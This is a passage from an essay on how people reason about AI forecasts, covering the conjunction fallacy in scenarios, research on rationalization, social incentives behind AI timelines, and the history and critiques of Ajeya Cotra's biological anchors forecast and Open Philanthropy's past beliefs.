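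Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. That July they did the same with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. For each event, one group estimated the probability of the outcome alone, while another estimated the probability of the outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's estimates.

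| Who | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |

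The professionals rated the suspension of relations more than three times as likely when it came with an invasion. The causal link between the two events seems to matter a great deal. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. That fell to 29% when the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men. AI scenarios consist largely of causal links, so they should be especially prone to this effect.

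But the forecasting experiments don't show which estimate was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have guessed too high because the story swayed them. Or the others may have guessed too low because they overlooked a plausible route to a diplomatic crisis, in which case the scenario improved the estimate. A defender of AI scenarios could say the same about someone who rates the risk near zero because she can't imagine how a catastrophe would happen.

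Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is less favourable to scenarios. They suggest that people start with how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, then don't lower that estimate enough for the chance that the cause never occurs. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on its probability, but warn against using them as the main way to estimate it. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies the lesson to futurists, asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

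### What critics can test

It is also hard to change the wider judgment by refuting one illustration. Suppose an author believes there are twenty mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance. She publishes a story about one route, and a critic proves that route impossible. Her estimate of the total risk should fall only from 20% to about 19%, so she can fairly say that the critic has barely affected her view. But an author who had never thought of any other routes could say the same thing, and readers couldn't tell the two authors apart.

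Defenders reply that authors should label their illustrations and state the general claim separately, as Nielsen does. After the virus scenario, he asks whether there is any cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. This is his more extreme version of Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis. The virus is one candidate, and mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, are another. Because he states the general claim separately, readers can see that proving the virus couldn't exist would not refute it.

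In his 2023 notes, Nielsen also divides the worry about recipes for ruin into parts that a critic can attack one at a time. Humanity would be safe from them if no such recipe exists, if AI can't find one, if safeguards keep people from getting it, or if nobody who gets it is willing and able to use it. These parts are better targets than the biology of one imaginary virus, but they are still hard to test. Nielsen expects that he and his acquaintance will find out who was right when superintelligence arrives.

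Readers may also ignore a label that marks an argument as illustrative. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report for the Club of Rome, warned that its graphs of population and resources were "not exact predictions", but critics attacked it for predicting badly. The report was partly to blame, because it often described its model's variables as if they were the real world.

Readers can do some testing themselves. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes Dennett's advice, which he got from Douglas Hofstadter, to "turn all the knobs" on a thought experiment and see whether the intuition survives. A reader of Nielsen's scenario could replace the cult with a government, or the virus with mirror bacteria. If she is still worried, her worry doesn't depend on those details. But it might disappear if she supposes that superintelligent AI stays too expensive for a cult to use. That would make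 the future price of AI worth arguing about, since Nielsen acknowledges in his postscript that he is assuming it will become cheap.

If an illustration is a sample of the author's wider judgment, refuting it should lower a reader's confidence in that judgment. Suppose a reader thinks an author is equally likely to be a good judge, 80% of whose observations hold up, or a poor one, 40% of whose observations do. If the reader checks one published observation and finds it wrong, the chance that the author is a good judge falls from 50% to 25%. If a second observation is also wrong, it falls to 10%. These figures assume that the author picked her examples at random. If she picked the ones she thought strongest, their failure is stronger evidence against the rest, and if she picked them for being vivid, it is weaker evidence. An author who labels an argument as an illustration should therefore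 also tell readers how she chose it.

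## The view that reasons are found after the belief is settled

An author who publishes an illustrative argument usually knows that her belief rests on something else, whereas one who rationalizes may sincerely think that her belief rests on reasons she found only after forming it. Some critics think that much of what people publish about AI risk is rationalization.

### Writing under a fixed conclusion

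Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs hint at which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays him more, and box B's owner outbids box A's. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond. Then he fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out the ones that favour A.

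The bidding determined what he wrote on the bottom line, so that line is evidence only of who paid more, whatever he writes above it. Yudkowsky contrasts him with a curious inquirer who first lists the signs on both boxes, then works out that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. Her page might look much like his, but she would have written a different number if the signs had been different.

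The facts on the arguer's page can still be useful to someone who didn't know them. Suppose there are twenty independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for one box or the other, and a buyer starts at 50%. The arguer lists ten signs for B. If the buyer thinks there are no others, she will be 98% confident in B. If she knows there are twenty and that he listed all those favouring B, she can infer that the other ten favour A and should stay at 50%. If he had found only three, she should be almost certain that the diamond is in A. Readers of an AI forecast written this way have a harder job, because they rarely know how many considerations the author left out.

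The quality of a conclusion also depends on what settled it. Yudkowsky describes a driver whose brakes squeal, and who looks for reasons to think the car is fine because he doesn't want to pay for repairs. His safety depends on the rule he actually followed, which is never to repair anything expensive. Some rules are better than that one. *Against the Bottom Line* lists several ways to arrive at a bottom line, including physics, the car's manual and a Ouija board, and raises the question of how good the chosen method was. If a forecaster settles on 2032 after ten years of watching AI closely and only then looks for arguments, the arguments add little, but the date may still be a good estimate.

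*The Bottom Line* ends by warning readers not to use the idea against conclusions they dislike, since anyone can call any opponent a clever arguer. Yudkowsky has nonetheless made a similar charge against Open Philanthropy over its AI forecasting.

### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't observe what causes their beliefs. If they are right, even an honest author may be unable to tell whether she is rationalizing. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

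They also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. One of the others, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the real one. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one hadn't.

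In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said that these had made them like him less. In fact, they found these things irritating because they disliked him. Similarly, someone's distrust of an AI company might lead her to find its safety arguments weak, and she might then mistakenly give their weakness as the reason for her distrust.

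Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain their own responses are mostly guessing at what would plausibly cause such a response. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A trend in computing power is a more plausible cause of a belief about AI timelines than wanting to fit in with colleagues, so an author will tend to credit the trend whichever one convinced her. This is a problem for anyone who asks for her "true rejection", Yudkowsky's term for the objection that really stops someone from agreeing.

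Other researchers dispute what the stocking experiment shows. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, suggests that it may be rational to give an implausible answer when a psychologist asks an impossible question, such as which of four identical pairs is best. He adds that failing to report a reason is different from being unable to report one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the experiment is about what caused people's decisions, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. That may defend introspection, but it doesn't help readers who want to know what caused an author's belief. Ericsson and Simon, quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, offer a more practical defense, which is that researchers can combine verbal reports with other data. A reader can do the same by comparing an author's account of her reasons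 with what she wrote earlier.

### Defending the opposite opinion

People can also give reasons for choices they never made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking for an explanation, and people gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

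Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did something similar with moral and political opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate from 1 to 9 how far they agreed with 12 statements. Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues such as government surveillance of email. The experimenters had stuck a slip of paper over part of the first page, and it came off when people folded the page back. This reversed the meaning of two statements that people then had to read aloud and explain. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

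Participants missed just over half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than others. Politically active people spotted reversed statements more often on current issues than on abstract principles, so being involved in a particular dispute may help somewhat in noticing reversals about it.

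The experiment shows that someone can fluently and sincerely defend a position they didn't hold a few minutes earlier, but the original answers may still have had reasons behind them. A person might have good reasons to oppose surveillance and still be able to think of some in favour. Hall and colleagues suggest that missing a reversal could partly reflect a sensible openness on complicated questions.

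### Tests on philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral puzzles influenced professional philosophers, who evaluate arguments for a living, about as much as it influenced other people. They gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of puzzles, and varied which puzzle came first. In one pair, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person, or by pushing one person into its path. People were more likely to judge the two actions the same way if they saw the push first.

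The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. Under the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing someone as a side effect, which would justify judging the push more harshly. Philosophers tended to accept or reject the doctrine in line with the judgments the order had encouraged. A philosopher who later cited the doctrine as her reason for those judgments would have the direction of influence partly backwards. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they found no such effect for a principle about harmful actions and omissions.

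Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The delay didn't reduce the order effects, and they were no smaller among people who said they were experts on these puzzles or had a stable opinion about them beforehand. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later research has confirmed the findings.

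### Why people might reason this way

In the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, published in 2001, people make most moral judgments by quick intuition and then look for reasons, largely to persuade others. His best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding. Interviewers told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception, and come to no harm. Many people condemned this and continued to do so after they had run out of reasons.

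Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that many people don't believe the story's claim that no harm was done. Someone who thinks the siblings were risking their relationship has a reason to condemn them, even if the interviewer won't accept it. Similarly, someone who still worries about AI after a sceptic has answered all her arguments may look dumbfounded when she actually doesn't believe one of the sceptic's assumptions.

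Hall and colleagues raise a different objection to Haidt, which is that if moral judgments came from gut feelings, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to people, and often they didn't. Some philosophers also deny that such findings threaten the idea that reasons justify moral judgments. As *A Tempered Rationalism for a Tempered Yuck Factor* explains, they can reply that the findings describe how people judge, not which judgments are correct.

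Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. On their theory, people look for reasons that support their own views but are fairly demanding when they assess other people's reasons. A group whose members disagree can therefore reach the truth even if all of them are rationalizing. This fits Hardwig's claim that a researcher's peers will catch her biases. But this kind of correction works only if critics stay in the discussion, and in Trammell's model the people with the most objections leave first.

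Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalizing can even improve a person's beliefs, because the instincts, habits and social norms that influence what people do often contain useful information. In his example, an infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If she then explains her action by inventing the belief that heights are dangerous, she has learned something true. A programmer might be unwilling to give an AI agent her passwords, and only afterwards work out that someone could trick it into leaking them. That reason may still be correct, because her reluctance came from years of experience with software.

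Cushman writes mainly about actions, and says he touches only superficially on how people rationalize beliefs. His argument also works best where instincts and habits have had a chance to be corrected. Nobody's habits come from experience with superintelligent AI, so a gut feeling about whether it would kill everyone probably contains much less information than an infant's fear of heights.

### Authors who spend months on a report

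The experiments differ greatly from writing a forecast. Participants usually answered within minutes, on questions they had little reason to research. An author who works on a report for months has drafts, data and colleagues who can object. Her arguments are also noticeable and plausible causes of her belief, the conditions under which Nisbett and Wilson expect people to explain themselves accurately.

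The effects may also be small. Stafford looked up the effect sizes in some studies cited as evidence of rationalization. In one, experimenters tricked people into thinking they had chosen a holiday destination, and their ratings shifted in its favour by about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 1%. In the founding experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict, the largest shift was about 13%. Effects of this size wouldn't move someone's forecast for transformative AI from 2070 to 2030.

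But small biases can compound in a long report. If a model multiplies ten inputs together and the author's hopes raise each one by 10%, the result will be about 2.6 times what it should be. Months of work also give her more time to find support for a conclusion she already favours. A 15-second delay is a poor guide to whether months of reflection would help or hurt.

Psychologists could identify the real causes in these experiments because they controlled those causes, for instance by showing the puzzles to different groups in different orders. Nobody can randomly assign AI researchers to different friends and funders and then compare their forecasts ten years later. The experiments give readers a good reason not to treat sincerity, fluency or expertise as proof that an author knows why she believes something, but they don't show how many published arguments about AI are rationalizations,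 or whether any particular one is. An early draft, or a date the author forecast before she built her model, would be better evidence about her than any of these experiments.

### Money, status and friends

The hidden causes suspected in AI debates are mostly social. In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor argued that social pressures were making people expect powerful AI too soon. An AI project seems more valuable if success is near, so people raising money have an incentive to say it is. She also thought rivalry encouraged exaggeration. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project frightened Americans into funding their own AI research. The Japanese project missed many of its goals, and some American scientists later said privately that colleagues had overstated the threat to get government money.

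Taylor argued that critics of AI research also lose status. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in 1965, his AI colleagues at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. She noted that when the researcher Gary Marcus criticized deep learning decades later, others complained that he had no alternative to offer. If critics must have a better plan for building AI before they speak, the public will mostly hear from people who have one. Taylor blamed motivated reasoning and didn't think most people were consciously lying, so she was accusing them of rationalizing.

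Some readers objected that "scam" was an unfair word for honest but biased reasoning. Others said there was at least as much pressure to predict distant dates, which sounded respectable. Many researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, and feared that hype would bring on another. Some people with short timelines kept quiet about them because near dates sounded crazy.

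One critic said that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias toward long timelines, so hers shouldn't change anyone's mind. She answered that she couldn't have done so without lying, and that hearing the case for one side is useful even when nobody presents the other. The critic's argument seems stronger. A list of the pressures on one side resembles the clever arguer's list of signs for box B, and readers can't tell which way the overall bias runs without a similar list for the other side.

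Six years later, one participant in the discussion admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and said that the boosters had been right about the direction of progress, whatever their incentives. Taylor had written that people were "being duped into believing a lie". She had also implied that she saw no merit in the technical arguments for human-level AI arriving soon, though she didn't claim to be sure it was more than 20 years away. Progress since then counts against her view of those arguments, but it doesn't refute her account of people's motives and the pressures on them.

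Incentives should still affect how much a reader defers to someone. Suppose a reader gives short timelines a 30% chance of being correct. A forecaster with nothing at stake would endorse them 90% of the time if they were correct and 10% if they weren't. Her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 9 and should raise the reader's estimate to 79%. If her funding depends on short timelines, she might endorse them 60% of the time even when they are wrong. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the reader's estimate should rise to 39%. Her funding makes her endorsement weaker evidence for short timelines, but not evidence against them. If she said, against her financial interest, that AI was far off, the reader should take that seriously.

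Friends and employers can have a similar influence without money changing hands. Someone whose colleagues all expect AI soon may find it embarrassing to disagree, and may hear mostly from people who share that expectation. One forum commenter complained that every funder he had asked about research on enhancing human intelligence, more than five in all, dismissed it because timelines were short. He thought this consensus rested largely on "vibes". Another replied that people form most hard-to-verify beliefs that way, and that it often works reasonably well. If the funders simply trust people they respect, they are deferring, which turns into rationalizing when they write up technical reasons that played no part in convincing them.

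### Reasons that authors withhold

Sometimes an author knows her real reason for a belief but chooses not to publish it. Taylor's essay begins with an AI organization that expected human-level AI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them might help someone build it sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. But a withheld reason isn't a rationalization, because the belief may depend on it, and it may be an excellent reason. If the author publishes a weaker argument instead, refuting that argument won't change her mind, and she can't explain why.

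Such secrecy can be sensible. If a researcher expects AI soon because she thinks two known techniques would work well together, saying so might prompt someone to combine them. Nielsen has a similar worry about publishing a detailed route to extinction. Other authors stay silent for their own sake. A student who hopes to advise governments might hide an unpopular opinion, and might also hide that she is doing so.

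Outsiders can't tell a good secret reason from a bad one, or from none at all. One of Taylor's readers gave the example of the Space Shuttle. In this account, the official economic case for the Shuttle was so poor that the Soviets assumed the Americans had a secret use for it. They built a copy to be ready when the secret came out, but there was no such use. People who assume that a respected AI organization must have good private reasons for its forecast could make the same mistake.

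An author can tell readers something about her reasons without disclosing them. She could publish her full probability distribution and say, for example, that 40% of her case rests on technical views she won't share and the rest on historical comparisons she will. Readers could then check the comparisons and decide how far to trust her on the technical views. She could also explain those views in confidence to someone both she and her critics trust.

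Many of these secrets also need to be kept only for a while. Once other researchers have combined the two techniques in public, she no longer speeds anything up by explaining why she expected it. If she deposits a sealed, dated statement of her reasons today, she can open it then and show readers what her forecast depended on. If she never agrees to open it after the techniques are common knowledge, readers should suspect that her reasons were weak.

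## The biological anchors forecast and Open Philanthropy's beliefs

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft forecast of transformative AI that became known as biological anchors. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors*, his guide on Astral Codex Ten, that Open Philanthropy had asked for the report and probably had most of the money in AI safety. Yudkowsky has since accused Open Philanthropy of reaching its beliefs about AI by bad methods and letting those beliefs control its grants. These are separate charges, since a forecast can shape a funder's beliefs without changing its grants.

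### From computation to a date

Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI, and when somebody could afford them. She counted an AI as transformative if it could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year.

Nobody knew how many operations that would take, so she used six guesses, or anchors. Three of the anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as a human brain. These three differ in their horizon, which is roughly how long a task runs before it is clear how well the AI did. For each anchor, the table gives her median estimate with the methods of 2020, how quickly she expected better methods to halve that estimate, and the weight she gave the anchor.

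| Anchor | Starting point | Operations | Halving time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, tasks of seconds | 10³¹ | 3 years | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, tasks of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 30% |
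| Long horizon | Brain-like network, tasks of years | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

In the model, chips also get cheaper, and companies spend more on training until the size of the economy limits them. Each anchor therefore implies a range of years in which training might become affordable, and the model uses the weights to combine these ranges into one probability distribution.

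The medium-horizon anchor, for example, requires 300 billion times as many operations as GPT-3 used. Cotra expected better methods, cheaper chips and higher spending together to multiply the computation effectively available by about 3.6 each year. In a simplified calculation at that constant rate, the gap closes in about 21 years, so training becomes affordable around 2041. The full model gives later dates because growth slows as spending and efficiency approach their limits, and because some anchors require far more computation. Its forecast was about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

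### Cotra's judgment calls

In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that the conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She had concentrated on the structure of the model, and she described the numbers as "very much in flux".

Like the weights, the comparison with the brain was a judgment call. Cotra guessed that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between other inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. This is a serious problem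 because the forecast depends on how far AI had come by a particular year.

Of Cotra's judgment calls, her estimate of how fast training methods would improve turned out to matter most. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 1/44 of the computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. An older survey by Katja Grace suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months in other areas.

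Cotra then lengthened these times to between two and three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark like AlexNet's but do not yet have a measure of progress toward transformative AI to aim at. She said this step left "massive room for judgment" and expected many readers to change it.

Roodman also questioned how she combined the anchors. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* reports that in April 2020 he mainly criticized the draft for its "ecumenical" approach to them.

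### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky objected to the whole method in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", published in December 2021. Engineers don't build things the way nature does, so he saw no reason to estimate how much computation an AI needs from the amount used by brains or evolution. He also expected researchers to discover new methods that a steady rate of improvement couldn't represent. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he thought somebody would probably find a faster one first. He later summarized what he had told Cotra, which was that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were clearly false, and that if he had to say which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

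Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, replied that month. He called biological anchors the biggest input to his own timelines apart from trust in other people's views. But he thought most of the critique didn't apply to people who used the report to put rough bounds on the date rather than to pinpoint it.

Karnofsky's reply is unusually direct evidence of what a reader's belief rested on. It suggests that the model was load-bearing for his view that transformative AI would probably arrive this century, but not for any particular year. This distinction is easy to miss because people remember the report for the year 2050.

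### Whether the model moved its author

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) says that the model's outputs were roughly close to her all-things-considered probabilities in 2020, because other ways of thinking about timelines gave her little reason to change them. If that is right, the model was load-bearing for her. But the outputs and her probabilities would also have agreed if she had adjusted the model's settings to fit a date she already believed, and she wrote this account two years later.

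Cotra's 2022 update is better evidence. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her three main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training AI on short-horizon tasks, and surprisingly fast progress in the field. She also listed reasons to expect later dates, including regulation and the need for massive investment. According to the wiki entry *Ajeya Cotra*, part of the change came from a newer model by her colleague Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

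If short-horizon training is enough, the 10³¹ anchor deserves more weight and the 10³⁸ anchor less. Cotra was therefore revising an input and letting it change her belief, as someone would if the model were load-bearing for her. But she also lowered the bar for what she was forecasting, which explains part of the ten-year change.

### Scott Alexander's review

Alexander's February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, revisits the forecast. He credits Cotra with predicting that AI would improve mainly through more computation, that companies would build enormous data centers, and that researchers could measure improvements in methods as multiples of computing power. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were also fairly close. But most people in the debate now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and he no longer finds Cotra's 2050s date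 plausible.

Alexander attributes most of the error to training methods, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. She also made a few smaller errors in the same direction. Overall, she forecast that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Davidson's version of the model gave 2030 when the analyst John Crox used the newer growth figures. Alexander concludes that misestimating one parameter can ruin a forecast.

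He thinks the choice of anchors mattered much less, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result. The reply *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects that averaging corrects for random error only if the method that produced the estimates is sound, and that a method that produced the evolution anchor probably isn't. More than 90% of the computation in that anchor comes from nematode worms, which have no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent.

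The reply also disputes Alexander's view that no new paradigm has appeared. Since about 2024, developers have improved AI by letting it do more computation while answering a question, as well as during training. Alexander considers this change too small to count as the breakthrough Yudkowsky predicted, while the reply attributes much of the recent acceleration to it. The reply agrees with Alexander that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates.

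Cotra's caveats were accurate, but they didn't protect readers from the error. Readers could change the model's settings, but her distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for variables such as the rate of algorithmic progress. If she had used a range for that rate, the model would probably have given early dates a much higher probability.

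### A mistake or a bottom line

One reader of the review suggested instead that social pressure might already have fixed the conclusion, so that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted some other setting. A comment on the *Contra Alexander* reply makes the charge more generally, saying that any bureaucracy can commission a 169-page report and pick someone who will very sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock it.

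In the simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress gives a wait of about 21 years. The wait would have been about 17 years if she had kept the 16-month halving time from the AlexNet paper, and 12 or 13 at the rate Alexander reports. Her decision to lengthen the halving time therefore accounts for less than half of the error from this input. The rest came from the AlexNet paper, a published study of image classifiers that understated later progress in language models. Pressure on Cotra can't explain that understatement, but it could explain why she relied so heavily on the paper.

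The errors all pointed the same way, which is mild evidence of bias. Four independent errors, each equally likely to go either way, would all fall on the same side one time in eight. But a shared cause needn't be social. Almost everyone underestimated AI progress in this period, including forecasters with no connection to Open Philanthropy.

### The same model with a date of 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, changed each setting in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. He mainly disagreed about how much computation training would have needed with the methods of 2020, and thought Cotra's distribution should shift substantially lower. He still called her report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and thought everyone's forecasts should start from a variation of it.

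The model's structure didn't determine the date. Crox reached 2030 by changing the model's growth rate for computation, while Kokotajlo did so mainly by changing its estimate of how much computation an AI needs. Accepting both corrections in full would give a date earlier than 2030. In the simplified calculation, cutting the requirement by a factor of 1,000 moves the date about five years earlier at Cotra's growth rate, and using the observed growth rate moves it about ten years earlier.

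The forecast's structure assumes that enough computation will eventually produce transformative AI, so it has no natural place for the belief that an undiscovered idea is the main obstacle. It also helps people who disagree identify which numbers to argue about. Kokotajlo said that he and Cotra differed on how much computation transformative AI would have required in 2020, which is far more useful to know than that one of them expected 2030 and the other 2050.

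Yudkowsky asked Kokotajlo why not admit, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, that the intuition comes first and people then look for settings they like. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think his intuition had come first. He remembered the model shifting his intuitions as he played with it, though he said it was hard to be exact about the cause. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that intuitions are still central to his own forecasts.

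This is Tolliver's pendulum problem with a real forecaster, since the finished spreadsheet looks the same whether or not he had already settled on a date. Yudkowsky's inference is too strong, though, because two people can in good faith get different dates from one model if they disagree about its inputs. Settling the matter for Kokotajlo would require a forecast that he wrote down before he opened the spreadsheet.

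### What Yudkowsky asked in 2025

In December, Yudkowsky (2025) publicly invited readers to contradict his criticism of Open Philanthropy in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He had been telling people in private that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had held bad beliefs about AI, which he described as a median timeline of 30 years or more and a risk of "utter AI ruin" under 10%. He thought these beliefs had controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His examples were Cotra's report and another Open Philanthropy report, by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him in person that both reports were representative, and that his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views.

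He also said in advance that he would change his mind if he saw evidence that, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people who expected AI sooner or thought it more dangerous had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count tolerance of internal dissent, or public statements such as one conceding a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2036, which he considered part of the problem.

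### What people at Open Philanthropy believed

Yudkowsky was largely right about Open Philanthropy's timelines. On LessWrong, under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that if he had to ascribe beliefs to the organization around 2020, he would choose a median timeline of about 30 years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin. Karnofsky pointed to a post he wrote in November 2021, which he said also described his views for several years before it. In it he gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and a two in three chance by 2100. That is later than Cotra's median, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who disagreed with her tended to expect longer timelines. Karnofsky now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 at more than 50%, and he credited Kokotajlo with being closer to the truth.

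But a median doesn't show how likely earlier dates are. The same post put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and Karnofsky wrote that he could sympathize with someone who said 40% or 50%. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher William MacAskill recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017. His impression was that people around the funder generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

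The charge fits Open Philanthropy's leadership less well on risk. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident that the odds of an AI takeover were under 10% or over 90%. He told Yudkowsky that he had held this view for most of the period. Oliver Habryka first thought the statement came after ChatGPT, but accepted it as reasonably good evidence once another reader corrected the date. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thought most people working on grants motivated by AI risk rated the danger higher than Carlsmith did in his report.

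The claim about Oxford fits the evidence worst. In 2017, the philosopher Toby Ord asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their timelines without seeing each other's answers. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. MacAskill admitted he had been wrong about timelines himself, but said nobody should treat him as representative of everyone at Oxford.

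One participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy said they took short AI timelines seriously. They didn't want this known because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

### Whether the reports were promotion

Shah didn't think Open Philanthropy had set out to promote a 30-year median. In his account, it published reports to improve the public discussion, and their conclusions differed. An earlier report by Davidson implied significantly later dates than Cotra's, while his later report, which modeled AI speeding up AI research, implied significantly earlier ones. The later report seems not to have been a reaction to the excitement about ChatGPT, though it came out two months after ChatGPT did. Someone who had worked on its engineering said that the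 basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT appeared.

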